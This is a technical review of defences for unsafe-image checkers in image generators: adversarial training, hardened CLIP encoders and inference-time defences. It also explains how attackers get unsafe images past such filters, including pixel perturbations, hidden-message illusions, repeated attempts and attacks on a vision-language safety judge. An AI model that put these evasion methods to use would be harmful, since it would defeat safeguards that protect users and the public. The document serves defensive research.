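The benefit is easiest to see in a linear checker, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1, s(x) = w·x + b. A positive score means "unsafe". An attacker who knows the weights and can change each pixel value by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If that sum is 300 and ε is 8/255, the score falls by about 9.4, so an image that scored 5 now scores −4.4 and passes.

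For this linear checker, min-max training amounts to subtracting 9.4 from every image's margin (how far its score lies on the correct side of zero) before computing the loss. Shrinking all the weights does not help, because the margins shrink in proportion, so the checker has to get its margin from different patterns.

Suppose unsafe images differ from safe ones in a faint texture, which changes pixel values by 0.02, and in a broad shape, which changes them by 0.2. The attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε, which is about 0.031 here. If the weights on the texture sum to 300, the texture adds 6 to the score of an unsafe image, but the attacker can remove 9.4. If the weights on the shape sum to 30, the shape also adds 6, but the attacker can remove only 0.94. A pattern is therefore reliable under attack only if it changes pixel values by more than ε. Ordinary training can produce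 a classifier that relies on either pattern, while min-max training moves the weights towards the shape. The classifier then loses whatever the texture contributed on ordinary images, which is one reason adversarially trained classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy.

There is some evidence that real networks change in a similar way, although they are not linear. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and adjusted it until its embedding matched that of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise with the original CLIP encoder, but showed the photograph's subject, colours and rough layout with adversarially trained encoders. Croce and colleagues suggest that this kind of training suppresses features without visible meaning and strengthens those that people would recognise.

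### Perturbations made once

The approach that needs the least computation skips the repeated inner search. The developer attacks a model once, stores the perturbed images and adds them to an otherwise ordinary training set. Muneer and Woo (2025) did this in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, using a dataset of a million pairs of prompts and images, half of them unsafe. Two fast versions of the SDXL diffusion model supplied 480,000 of the unsafe pairs, and the remaining 20,000 were perturbed items.

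Muneer and Woo's model classifies the image and prompt together. CLIP encodes both, and an attention layer then uses the prompt's embedding to select information from the image's embedding for the classifier. They tested the model against a published attack that alters both prompt and image. With four prompts per attack, the attack succeeded 80 to 85 percent of the time against three existing filters and 3.78 percent of the time against the new model. With one prompt, it succeeded 54 to 75 percent of the time against the existing filters and 2.22 percent of the time against the new model.

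It is unclear how much of this drop came from the perturbed images. They made up only 2 percent of the data, and the paper does not compare the classifier with one trained without them. Access to the prompt could account for much of the drop, since an unsafe request may still be recognisable when the image is misleading. The safe images were COCO photographs and pictures from an existing set of diffusion images, while SDXL made the unsafe ones, so a classifier could also have learned to recognise the generator. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 classifier could similarly have learned to recognise pasted edges if its developers had not added harmless patches.

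The test is also weak because Muneer and Woo used the same published attack to make the training perturbations and to evaluate the model, and they do not describe recomputing the image perturbations against the finished model. The result is therefore better evidence of robustness to a known attack than to an attacker who adapts.

For a given set of weights in the linear checker, the worst perturbation is the same pattern on every unsafe image. If a developer trains the checker on stored images with that pattern, it can learn to treat the pattern itself as evidence of unsafe content. It would then classify every stored example correctly, but an attacker who looked at the new weights would compute a different pattern. Recomputing the perturbations at each training step removes this shortcut.

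### Training the whole classifier

Standard adversarial training recomputes perturbations against the complete checker and updates all its weights, using the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Its main advantage is that the inner search looks for changes that flip the checker's decision, so training effort does not go into perturbations that only move the embedding.

Adversarial training needs a large set of labelled unsafe images and a computationally intensive inner search for the worst-case perturbation of each one. If the policy changes, the developer has to relabel images and may have to repeat the training. Updating a large encoder on a narrow set of images can also damage what it learned from hundreds of millions of others.

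Freezing the encoder and training only the head on worst-case images would take less compute, but small pixel changes could still move an image's embedding as far as before.

Full adversarial training would take the least compute for small classifiers such as NudeNet, which may also need it most. Qu and colleagues found NudeNet the least robust of the seven open-source checkers they attacked, and concluded that classifiers built on large pretrained networks are more robust than small ones trained from scratch. That advantage appears mainly against weak attacks, since PGD also reversed nearly all the correct decisions of the conventional CLIP-based checkers.

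### Hardening only the encoder

The third approach applies adversarial training to the image encoder, while the definition of "unsafe" stays in the checker that uses the embedding. Many checkers use the same few encoders, so one hardened encoder could serve all of them.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the encoder with ImageNet's labels. For each of the K class names it encodes a caption t_k, such as "A photo of a dog", with CLIP's text network ψ. The score for class k is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the caption's, f_k(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)), where φ is the image encoder. The loss for an image of class y is

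L_TeCoA = max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} −log( exp(f_y(x + δ)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x + δ)) )

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so the loss is small only if the image stays closest to the right caption even under the worst permitted perturbation.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this loss. It protects only distances to ImageNet's captions, so training can distort the embedding for anything those class names do not cover, including the nudity and gore a checker needs to detect. Cosine similarity also ignores the embedding's length, which can drift during training without changing the loss. This drift does not harm a checker that uses cosine similarity, but it can affect vision-language models such as LLaVA, which use the embedding's length.

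Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or captions. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and trains the new one to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original gave to the clean image:

L_FARE = max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖²

The perturbation budget includes zero, so a small loss also means that the new encoder's outputs for clean images are close to the old encoder's. Ideally, an operator could use the new encoder with an existing head without retraining the head.

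Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound that makes this more precise. If fine-tuning moves an image's embedding by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the embedding (the longer of the old and new lengths). The same inequality holds for a perturbed image. For an embedding of length 10, a shift of 0.5 can change the similarity by at most 0.1. That would be too loose for the Stable Diffusion filter, which uses an adjustment of just 0.01 to change its strictness. Guaranteeing a change below 0.01 would require a shift below 0.05. The bound holds for every image, but training is not guaranteed to keep d small on images unlike the training set.

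The replacement works to some extent in vision-language models. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 without changing the rest of the model. Its average score on four captioning and question-answering tests rose from 1.0 to 26.3 under attack at 4/255, but fell from 76.2 to 65.0 on clean images. With a TeCoA encoder, it scored 24.0 under attack and 55.2 on clean images. PerspectiveVision, the safety judge that Qu and colleagues built, is a fine-tuned LLaVA, so the same replacement is worth trying there, although these scores do not show how well it would preserve safety judgements.

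### Nudity detection with hardened encoders

Croce and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on unsafe images. They used a public collection of ordinary and explicit pictures, which is not a benchmark of diffusion outputs. They drew three reference pools of 500 images each from this collection: neutral pictures as the safe class, pornography as the unsafe class, and suggestive pictures as a buffer for uncertain cases. Their checker gives each new image the class of the reference image with the most similar embedding, so the result depends almost entirely on the encoder. The test sets, of 1,000 images for the safe and unsafe classes, did not overlap with the pools.

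The encoders were adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs with perturbations of up to 4/255, then tested against a grey-box attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images each system classified correctly, for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a transformer (ViT-B/16).

| Encoder | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
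| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
| FARE, ConvNeXt-B | 92.2 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 50.6 |
| TeCoA, ConvNeXt-B | 79.0 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 92.6 | 4.0 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE, ViT-B/16 | 94.8 | 74.4 | 85.2 | 54.4 |
| TeCoA, ViT-B/16 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 64.2 | 44.8 |

FARE made the encoder much more robust to attack. Under attack, accuracy on unsafe images fell from 91.6 percent to 4.2 percent with the ordinary ConvNeXt-B encoder, but only from 92.2 percent to 75.0 percent with the FARE version. FARE did not reduce clean accuracy on unsafe images and reduced it by less than a point on safe ones, although the share of unperturbed safe images that it classified as unsafe rose from 4.0 to 7.2 percent. The robustness came from training on photographs of everyday objects such as dogs and cars, without any unsafe-image labels.

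FARE protected safe images less well. The ConvNeXt-B version correctly classified only 50.6 percent of them under an attack designed to make them look unsafe, possibly because neutral pictures vary more than pornography does. Five hundred references would then cover them thinly, and a small perturbation could move an image closer to a different class. This error is less urgent for most operators because few people want their own harmless images blocked, but it could matter if someone wanted to get another person's pictures removed.

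TeCoA did worse than FARE on clean images, and with the transformer it recognised only 32.2 percent of unsafe images before any attack. Croce and colleagues attribute TeCoA's losses to its supervised training, which damages the embedding for images far from ImageNet, and these results fit that explanation well. The difference between the two network designs is harder to explain, and it suggests that a hardening method may not work equally well on every encoder.

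The suggestive class, which acts as a buffer, complicates the comparison because it received some of the attacked unsafe images that the ConvNeXt-B FARE system misclassified. The system classified only 18.6 percent of all attacked unsafe images as safe, compared with 89.0 percent for ordinary CLIP. An operator who held back suggestive images for review would care most about this number. By that measure, TeCoA looks better than FARE, at 8.2 percent.

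But TeCoA classified 9.8 percent of unsafe images as safe with no attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the worst-case rate cannot be lower than 9.8 percent. The transformer version's accuracy on unsafe images also went up under attack, so the attack was evidently not the strongest possible against these systems. Some weakness is to be expected because the attacker did not have the reference images, and the FARE results could also be worse against an attacker who did.

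FARE also worked on DINO, an image encoder that its developers trained without captions. Under attack, ordinary DINO recognised 12.7 percent of unsafe images and the FARE version 67.1 percent. Croce and colleagues also fine-tuned the ConvNeXt-B FARE encoder on human judgements of image similarity, without adversarial examples. Its accuracy on attacked unsafe images rose slightly, to 78.8 percent, but its accuracy without an attack fell to 85.0 percent on unsafe images and 78.4 percent on safe ones. Ordinary fine-tuning after adversarial training therefore need not destroy the robustness, though it may make the checker less accurate on images that have not been attacked.

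Croce and colleagues dropped the buffer class to compare these systems with the LAION detector, which outputs only two classes. All the CLIP and FARE figures below are for ConvNeXt-B.

| Checker | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6 | 28.2 | 98.2 | 13.1 |
| CLIP with references | 99.4 | 4.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| FARE with references | 98.4 | 82.8 | 92.2 | 56.4 |
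| LAION detector or FARE | 99.8 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 9.3 |

On clean unsafe images, the FARE system came within about a point of the LAION detector with less than 1 percent as many labelled images, but it was six points worse on clean safe images. Croce and colleagues kept the pools small because storing many explicit images on their servers was a problem, and they expect more references to improve the results.

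The last row shows a system that blocks an image if either checker flags it. It caught 91.0 percent of attacked unsafe images but blocked more safe ones. The 91.0 percent figure comes from attacking the two checkers separately and counting an image as caught if at least one withstood its own attack. This is cautious because a real attacker would need a single perturbation that fooled both. Against an attacker who has the LAION detector's head, the guarantee is only what FARE provides alone.

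### Changes to the recipe in 2026

Most recent work still hardens the image encoder but changes the training data or the inner search. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that ImageNet is the wrong training set because it biases a general encoder towards a fixed list of objects. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains on a million images and captions from the web with the same kind of loss that OpenAI used to train CLIP. It perturbs all the images in each batch of 256 pairs together so that they match the wrong captions, then trains the encoder to match each perturbed image with its own caption.

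Web captions are often inaccurate, and perturbing images to match them less well can push embeddings far from where they started. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds one penalty that limits how far the embeddings of perturbed images move, which is close to FARE's objective, and another that limits how much the match between images and captions changes. The table shows average accuracy on 14 object- and scene-recognition datasets. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

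| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.0 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 |

Adding only the penalty on embeddings raised clean accuracy from 54.3 to 57.5 percent and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The penalty on matches mainly improved robust accuracy. More web data improved both kinds of accuracy, and using more than a million pairs would probably improve them further. Training the text network along with the image encoder reduced robust accuracy to 33.9 percent, which supports hardening the image encoder alone.

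TeCoA was more robust than FARE in Xing and colleagues' object-recognition tests, but FARE did better on nudity. Two differences between the tests could explain this. TeCoA's training task is closer to object recognition than to nudity detection. Xing and colleagues also trained every encoder with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and two rounds of PGD, while the encoders in the nudity experiment had a budget of 4/255. A developer choosing between them should therefore give more weight to tests on unsafe images than to general benchmark rankings.

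The small training budget also limits how useful AdvFLYP currently is for a checker. When Xing and colleagues raised the attack budget to 4/255, the full version's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 4.0 percent. The FARE encoder still recognised three-quarters of the unsafe images at twice that budget, though separating pornography from neutral pictures is an easier task than AdvFLYP's, which was to pick one of many object classes.

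There is only weak evidence so far that training on web images helps with paintings and drawings, which ordinary checkers often miss. On a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the full version of AdvFLYP scored 42.5 percent under attack, compared with 41.0 percent for PMG-AFT, an extension of TeCoA trained on ImageNet. The two scored about the same on sketches. PMG-AFT was well ahead on ImageNet's own photographs, at 39.4 percent to 31.2 percent, so part of its robustness was specific to its training set.

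*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the text used in the inner search. In TeCoA, a perturbation has to move a picture of a dog away from a single phrase, "A photo of a dog". Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that such perturbations always reduced the image's similarity to the original phrase, but reduced its similarity to richer descriptions of the same animal only 64.8 percent of the time. The perturbations often depend more on the wording of the phrase than on the concept, so an encoder trained on them is trained against attacks that are weaker than they seem.

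The SAFT method asks a language model to describe each class, keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name, and computes perturbations that reduce the average similarity to all five. On 15 datasets not used in training, it scored 35.4 percent under a 100-round PGD attack at 1/255, compared with 31.5 percent for TGA-ZSR, the best earlier method. Under AutoAttack the lead shrank to about one point, 30.1 percent against 28.9. Filtering out poor descriptions accounted for 1.7 points of the PGD score, and the extra text raised training time per batch from 1.01 to 1.41 seconds.

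SAFT's idea would suit checkers that compare images with short texts, as the Stable Diffusion filter does, because "nudity", like "dog", can be described in many ways. In the SAFT paper's test of a larger CLIP model, SAFT appears to beat FARE by ten points under attack, but its clean and attacked scores are identical to the second decimal on three of the 15 datasets. That is very unlikely for a real attack and looks like a copying error. The two papers also report different results for TGA-ZSR, whose loss SAFT builds on. Xing and colleagues measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.07 percent, while Zhang and colleagues report 28.9 percent.

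Other work from the same year reports smaller gains on general image tasks. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) improves on FARE by an average of 2.5 points on clean images and 6.4 points under attack at 1/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) gains 1.2 points over FARE at 2/255 and 1.4 points at 4/255. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the older TeCoA and FARE objectives, on the grounds that TeCoA gets its robustness from text features and FARE from image features. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), whose comparisons include AdvFLYP, improves classification under attack by 1.2 to 2.9 points over the strongest earlier methods. These gains are much smaller than the difference between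 an ordinary encoder and any hardened one.

### The missing experiment on diffusion outputs

A brief literature search found no study that runs min-max training directly on diffusion outputs to harden an unsafe-image checker. Muneer and Woo come closest, but they generated their perturbations only once and gave their model the prompt. Croce and colleagues used the full min-max procedure, but they trained on ImageNet photographs and tested the resulting model on a general collection of explicit images.

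Evidence is mixed on how well this robustness carries over to generated images. Croce and colleagues also tested whether encoders could identify which of two synthetic pictures people judged more similar to a third. Under attack at 4/255, ordinary CLIP with ConvNeXt-B never matched the human judgements, while the FARE version matched them 74.3 percent of the time. The robustness that FARE learns from photographs therefore carries over to synthetic pictures, at least for judging similarity. But Qu and colleagues found that safety checkers were easier to attack on generated images than on real ones, so the figure of 75.0 percent for unsafe images could well be lower on diffusion outputs.

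FARE would make the missing experiment fairly easy to run. Its loss needs no labels, and Schlarmann and colleagues point out that it can use any set of images. They chose ImageNet only to allow a fair comparison with TeCoA. A developer could harden an encoder on millions of generated images in many styles without first labeling them safe or unsafe. People would still have to label the reference images or the head's training set, and a separate set of generated images for the attack test.

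## The case that retraining the checker is not enough

A sceptic may accept that retraining improves a checker's scores but doubt that it makes an image generator much safer. These scores come from testing one image at a time, often with a limit on how much each pixel can change. People who want an unsafe picture can try many images, with no limit on how much the pixels change.

### The same meaning in different pixels

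Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set out this objection in full in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Their "content troll" wants to get any objectionable picture past a filter, so has no original image to stay close to, unlike the attacker in most research on adversarial examples. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible, and found no convincing example.

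A perturbation budget also excludes changes that hardly anyone would notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit classifier that was then the most robust to bounded pixel changes. When they altered only the background, leaving each digit readable, the classifier got none right. A generator's user can make much larger changes by rewording the prompt to get a different picture with the same unsafe content. Training on every image within 8/255 of the first picture doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch the second.

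Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, studied an extreme case in which ordinary objects in a generated scene are arranged to form a hateful word or symbol. People found the message in 1,571 of 1,860 images, but the Stable Diffusion filter blocked only 3.0 percent of the full set. Q16, the best of six classifiers, caught 21 percent of the hidden words and 25 percent of the hidden symbols, compared with 70 and 85 percent when the same messages were in plain view. GPT-4o recognised every plain message but only 2 to 3 percent of the hidden ones.

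CLIP's embeddings grouped these pictures by scene, regardless of the message they contained. Hardening with FARE would probably not help, because FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce the original encoder's embeddings, so the new embeddings would leave out the same information.

Wider training data is a better answer here. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, an attacker whose method does not depend on the checker produces a fixed distribution of images, which the developer can sample and train on. *Hate in Plain Sight* reports such an experiment on about 3,000 illusions, half of them harmless. A new head on a frozen CLIP encoder classified 62 percent of the test images correctly, and also fine-tuning the encoder raised this to 82 percent. The best version, which combined full fine-tuning with Q16's method of tuning two text embeddings, reached 94 percent. Its precision implies that it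 wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the harmless illusions. The same 62 messages probably appeared in both the training and test images, so the result may not hold for a new symbol.

Adversarial training could also help with changes it was not designed for, such as repainting in oils, if it makes an encoder rely more on shape. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three networks on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface, such as a cat's shape with elephant skin. Among answers that matched one of the two objects, about 25 percent matched the shape for the ordinary versions and about 67 percent for the adversarially trained versions.

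The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on altered images. Both versions of the network had classified the original images correctly.

| Alteration | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced to black and white | 17.0 | 53.9 |
| Reduced to a silhouette | 4.0 | 22.3 |
| Repainted in a random style | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| Cut into squares and shuffled | 58.0 | 34.5 |

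Repainted images come closest to the oil-painting problem, and adversarial training raised accuracy on them by only five points. For another of the networks, GoogLeNet, it slightly lowered accuracy. The drop in accuracy on shuffled images is also a concern, because a checker that depends on outlines might do worse on close-ups, which show skin but little of the body's shape.

The gain may be smaller still for checkers built on CLIP. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP is already biased towards shape. Fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened this bias, but fine-tuning with a loss like CLIP's preserved it, which favours AdvFLYP. Researchers also disagree about the underlying theory. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that ordinary networks have a texture bias, and *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape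 Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) describes an experiment that found no clear causal link between shape bias and robustness.

In Croce and colleagues' tests on unattacked images, hardening one CLIP encoder against attacks raised its agreement with people about which synthetic images look alike from 85.1 to 91.1 percent. Robust features therefore probably help somewhat with changes of style and layout, but the evidence does not support relying on them.

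### Repeated attempts

If a checker catches 98 percent of unsafe images and attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). For a miss rate m and n attempts, the chance is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. Hardening the checker can lower m, but it does not limit how many attempts a user makes.

| Miss rate | Chance of a miss in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 500 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
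|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% | 35 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% | 693 |

Halving the miss rate roughly doubles the number of attempts a user needs to get an unsafe image past the checker. That is a real improvement, but a small one if each attempt is free and takes a few seconds.

Adversarial training can even make a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. This makes it easier to carry out what Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", in which someone submits unaltered images until the classifier makes an ordinary mistake. In the two-class nudity test, the FARE encoder missed 1.6 percent of unaltered unsafe images and ordinary CLIP missed 0.6 percent. At those rates, the chance of at least one miss in 50 independent attempts would be 55 percent with FARE and 26 percent with CLIP. The difference rests on only a few images.

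Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly disagrees. He argues that the frequency of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that developers should weight accuracy on clean and adversarial inputs by how often they expect an attack. In one comparison he cites, a hardened classifier was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. An upload filter might meet that condition, but a hosted generator probably would not, because its users cannot set individual pixel values.

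However, the independence assumption is often wrong. Images from one prompt share a subject and often a style, so a checker that catches the first is likely to catch the next. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, measured a similar pattern in generator output. They made ten images for each of a set of sexual prompts with FLUX.1-dev and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, which 16.5 percent were. If unsafe images had occurred independently of the prompt, 83.5 percent of the prompts would have produced at least one, but only 44.6 percent did. These figures describe the generator's output, but a checker's misses probably cluster by prompt too.

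In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how clustering affects repeated attempts, using attempts to get forbidden answers from language models with 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt with success chance p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over prompts, the failure rate fell much more slowly, because a few prompts had a tiny p and took very many attempts to succeed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that this average follows a clean power law, so extrapolating from a few attempts to thousands is risky.

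Suppose a checker misses half of the images from 4 percent of unsafe prompts and catches everything from the rest, so its average miss rate is 2 percent. Someone who picks one prompt at random and tries it 50 times has about a 4 percent chance of getting an unsafe image through, compared with 64 percent if the misses were spread evenly across prompts. But someone who switches to a new random prompt for each of the 50 attempts still has a 64 percent chance, and after finding a weak prompt can get an unsafe image through on about every second attempt.

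The effect of hardening depends on which misses it removes. Halving the miss rate on the weak prompts lowers the average miss rate to 1 percent, but 50 attempts at a weak prompt will still almost certainly succeed. Fixing half of the weak prompts completely also lowers the average to 1 percent, and it halves the chance of success for someone who sticks to one prompt. Developers should therefore report how many prompts ever get an unsafe image through, as well as the share of unsafe images that get through.

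The best reply to the repeated-attempts argument is that a provider can limit the number of attempts. Gilmer and colleagues note that a website might ban someone after a single blocked upload. If a provider suspends accounts after three blocked images and the classifier misses 2 percent of unsafe images, a user has a 6 percent chance of getting one through before suspension. Halving the miss rate cuts that chance to 3 percent. Hardening the classifier therefore helps much more with such a limit than without one, at least until the user opens another account.

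False positives make it hard to apply strict limits on the number of blocked images per user. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent and independent errors, someone who makes 300 harmless pictures has a 58 percent chance of having at least three of them blocked. A limit on the proportion of images blocked would be fairer than a limit on the number.

### Defences at inference

A provider can also leave the checker unchanged and test each verdict more thoroughly. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025) observe in *SC-Pro* that a prompt that gets an unsafe image past a checker often stops working after a slight change. Their method slightly alters either the starting noise or the numbers that represent the prompt, and generates a picture from each altered version. The checker inspects 16 pictures in total, and the request passes only if the share judged safe exceeds a threshold. One variant samples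 changes in random directions at a fixed distance from the original, and the other samples them along a circle that passes through the original.

The table shows the percentage of 200 prompts in each set that passed without and with the random-direction variant applied to the prompt. Park and colleagues chose thresholds that let through at least 85 percent of harmless prompts.

| Checker and generator | Harmless prompts | Human-written unsafe prompts | Machine-optimised unsafe prompts |
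|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter, SD 1.5 | 98.7 → 88.7 | 48.7 → 12.3 | 67.3 → 18.7 |
| Unsafe Diffusion classifier, SD 1.5 | 98.8 → 97.5 | 50.8 → 24.5 | 63.0 → 38.7 |
| Q16, SD 1.5 | 91.5 → 86.0 | 83.8 → 74.5 | 72.7 → 53.2 |
| Stable Diffusion filter, SDXL | 98.5 → 96.0 | 77.5 → 57.0 | 69.0 → 45.5 |

The first row shows a large improvement, but the share of harmless prompts blocked rose from 1.3 to 11.3 percent. A fair comparison would also include the original filter, made strict enough to block as many harmless prompts, since that needs no extra computation. Adding noise to the finished image instead of regenerating it reduced the pass rate for machine-optimised prompts from 67.3 to 37.0 percent, so much of the benefit may be available without 16 generations.

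SC-Pro corrects a checker's occasional misses better than its systematic ones. Q16 misses most generated nudity, and running it 16 times helped little with human-written prompts. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) found that unsafe prompts often keep producing unsafe images when the starting noise changes. Repeated checks therefore give a checker that usually recognises the content more chances to catch it, but they do not help one that fails to recognise it. Retraining addresses that weakness, and SC-Pro can use a retrained checker without modification.

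The full method adds considerable computation, taking 65.27 seconds per check on an older V100 graphics processor. Running the probes on a model that generates an image in a single step reduced this to 2.48 seconds. But with the Stable Diffusion filter, this faster version let through 54.8 percent of the human-written unsafe prompts, compared with 48.7 percent for the filter alone. It worked better with the Unsafe Diffusion classifier, reducing the share that passed from 50.8 to 32.8 percent.

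SC-Pro also loses most of its advantage once attackers know about it. When the attack was adapted to SC-Pro, the pass rate for machine-optimised prompts rose from about 18 to 60 percent, close to the ordinary attack's 67 percent without the defence. Finding 200 such prompts took seven days on one V100 GPU, or about 50 minutes each. That would deter casual users, but not someone who wanted a few prompts to reuse or share.

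Purification changes the image before the checker reads it, to try to remove an attacker's perturbation. *Adaptive Clustering of Robust Semantic Representations for Adversarial Image Purification* (Silva, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps an image's coarse structure and rebuilds its fine detail from patterns learned on clean photographs. Under the most damaging of three attacks, the method raised an ordinary unsafe-image classifier's accuracy from 5.8 to 80.8 percent, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. However, the attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, so these results do not show how well the method would resist an adaptive attack. Larger perturbations also affect the coarse structure, which the method does not change.

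Preprocessing can help with hidden meaning as well as hidden noise. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, blurring the illusions and then increasing their contrast raised the share that Q16 caught from 21 to 82 percent, without any retraining. That figure covers only hateful images, so it does not measure how many harmless images the preprocessing would cause Q16 to block.

Defences at inference can be combined with adversarial training, though the gains are not simply additive. Purification raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier from 53.8 to 82.7 percent in Silva and colleagues' most damaging test, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 86.9 to 83.9 percent. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a defence that adjusts the image at inference to counter an attack. This defence helped adversarially trained encoders less than ordinary CLIP, because it depends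 on the encoder's sensitivity to small pixel changes, which adversarial training reduces. It helped FARE encoders more than TeCoA ones, so a developer who plans to combine adversarial training with a defence at inference should choose the two together.

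## Are the reported white-box gains real?

Qu and colleagues and Schlarmann and colleagues both attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vision-language model that became PerspectiveVision after fine-tuning, and got very different results. In Qu and colleagues' test, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), the model kept 71.2 percent of its correct safety judgements on real images. In Schlarmann and colleagues' test, its score on a set of questions about photographs fell from 74.5 to 2.9 with a slightly smaller budget of 2/255, and to 0.0 at 4/255.

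The disagreement matters because PerspectiveVision, which learned only from ordinary labelled images, kept 92.6 percent of its correct answers under the same attack as in the first test. If that figure is right, developers can get strong white-box robustness from more varied training data and skip adversarial training. The varied data would even beat adversarial training, since LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 kept about 60 percent of its score on the photograph questions, falling from 68.3 without an attack to 40.7 at 2/255.

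Part of the gap could arise because an attack on a safety judge has to produce one particular answer, while almost any wrong answer counts as a success for a question about a photograph. But Schlarmann and colleagues also made undefended LLaVA write attacker-chosen text at 4/255, so requiring a specific answer is not much of an obstacle at that budget. LLaVA's language model also receives the picture only through a CLIP encoder, the same kind of network used in the conventional filters that PGD defeated almost completely.

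### How a failed attack can look like a defence

A robust accuracy figure does not show whether harmful perturbations are absent or the attack was too weak to find them.

PGD follows the gradient, so it fails when the gradient is missing or misleading, even if many harmful perturbations exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "obfuscated gradients" and describes three kinds of defence that cause it. The first includes a step with no usable gradient, as a checker would if it rounded or recompressed the image first. The second is random, so the gradient for one random crop of the image is a poor guide to the next. The third runs a network many times in a row, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

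The field learned this lesson in 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks designed around the masking could get past them. The paper also gave researchers five warning signs:

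- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than one that uses them.
- Some images survive even when the attacker can change them without limit.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats the second sign as a strong indication of masking, and adds that a defence that keeps fair accuracy under gradient-free attacks may combine masking with some real improvement. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence is sound, as many researchers had come to do, because the signs do not cover every case of masking.

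Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to make robustness results depend less on each researcher's settings. It sets step sizes automatically, uses more than one loss function and includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack in the set. When they ran it on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case.

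An attack can also fail because of its loss function. Suppose that, before conversion to probabilities, a checker's score for "unsafe" is 20 higher than its score for "safe". The probability of "safe" is then about two in a billion. If the attack lowers the log-probability of "unsafe", its gradient is multiplied by that tiny number, which half-precision arithmetic can round to zero, so the image never changes. Raising the log-probability of "safe" instead avoids this problem, because the gradient is multiplied by almost 1. Precision also matters in practice. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked at half precision first, then ran a stronger, slower attack at single precision on the images where the first attack had failed.

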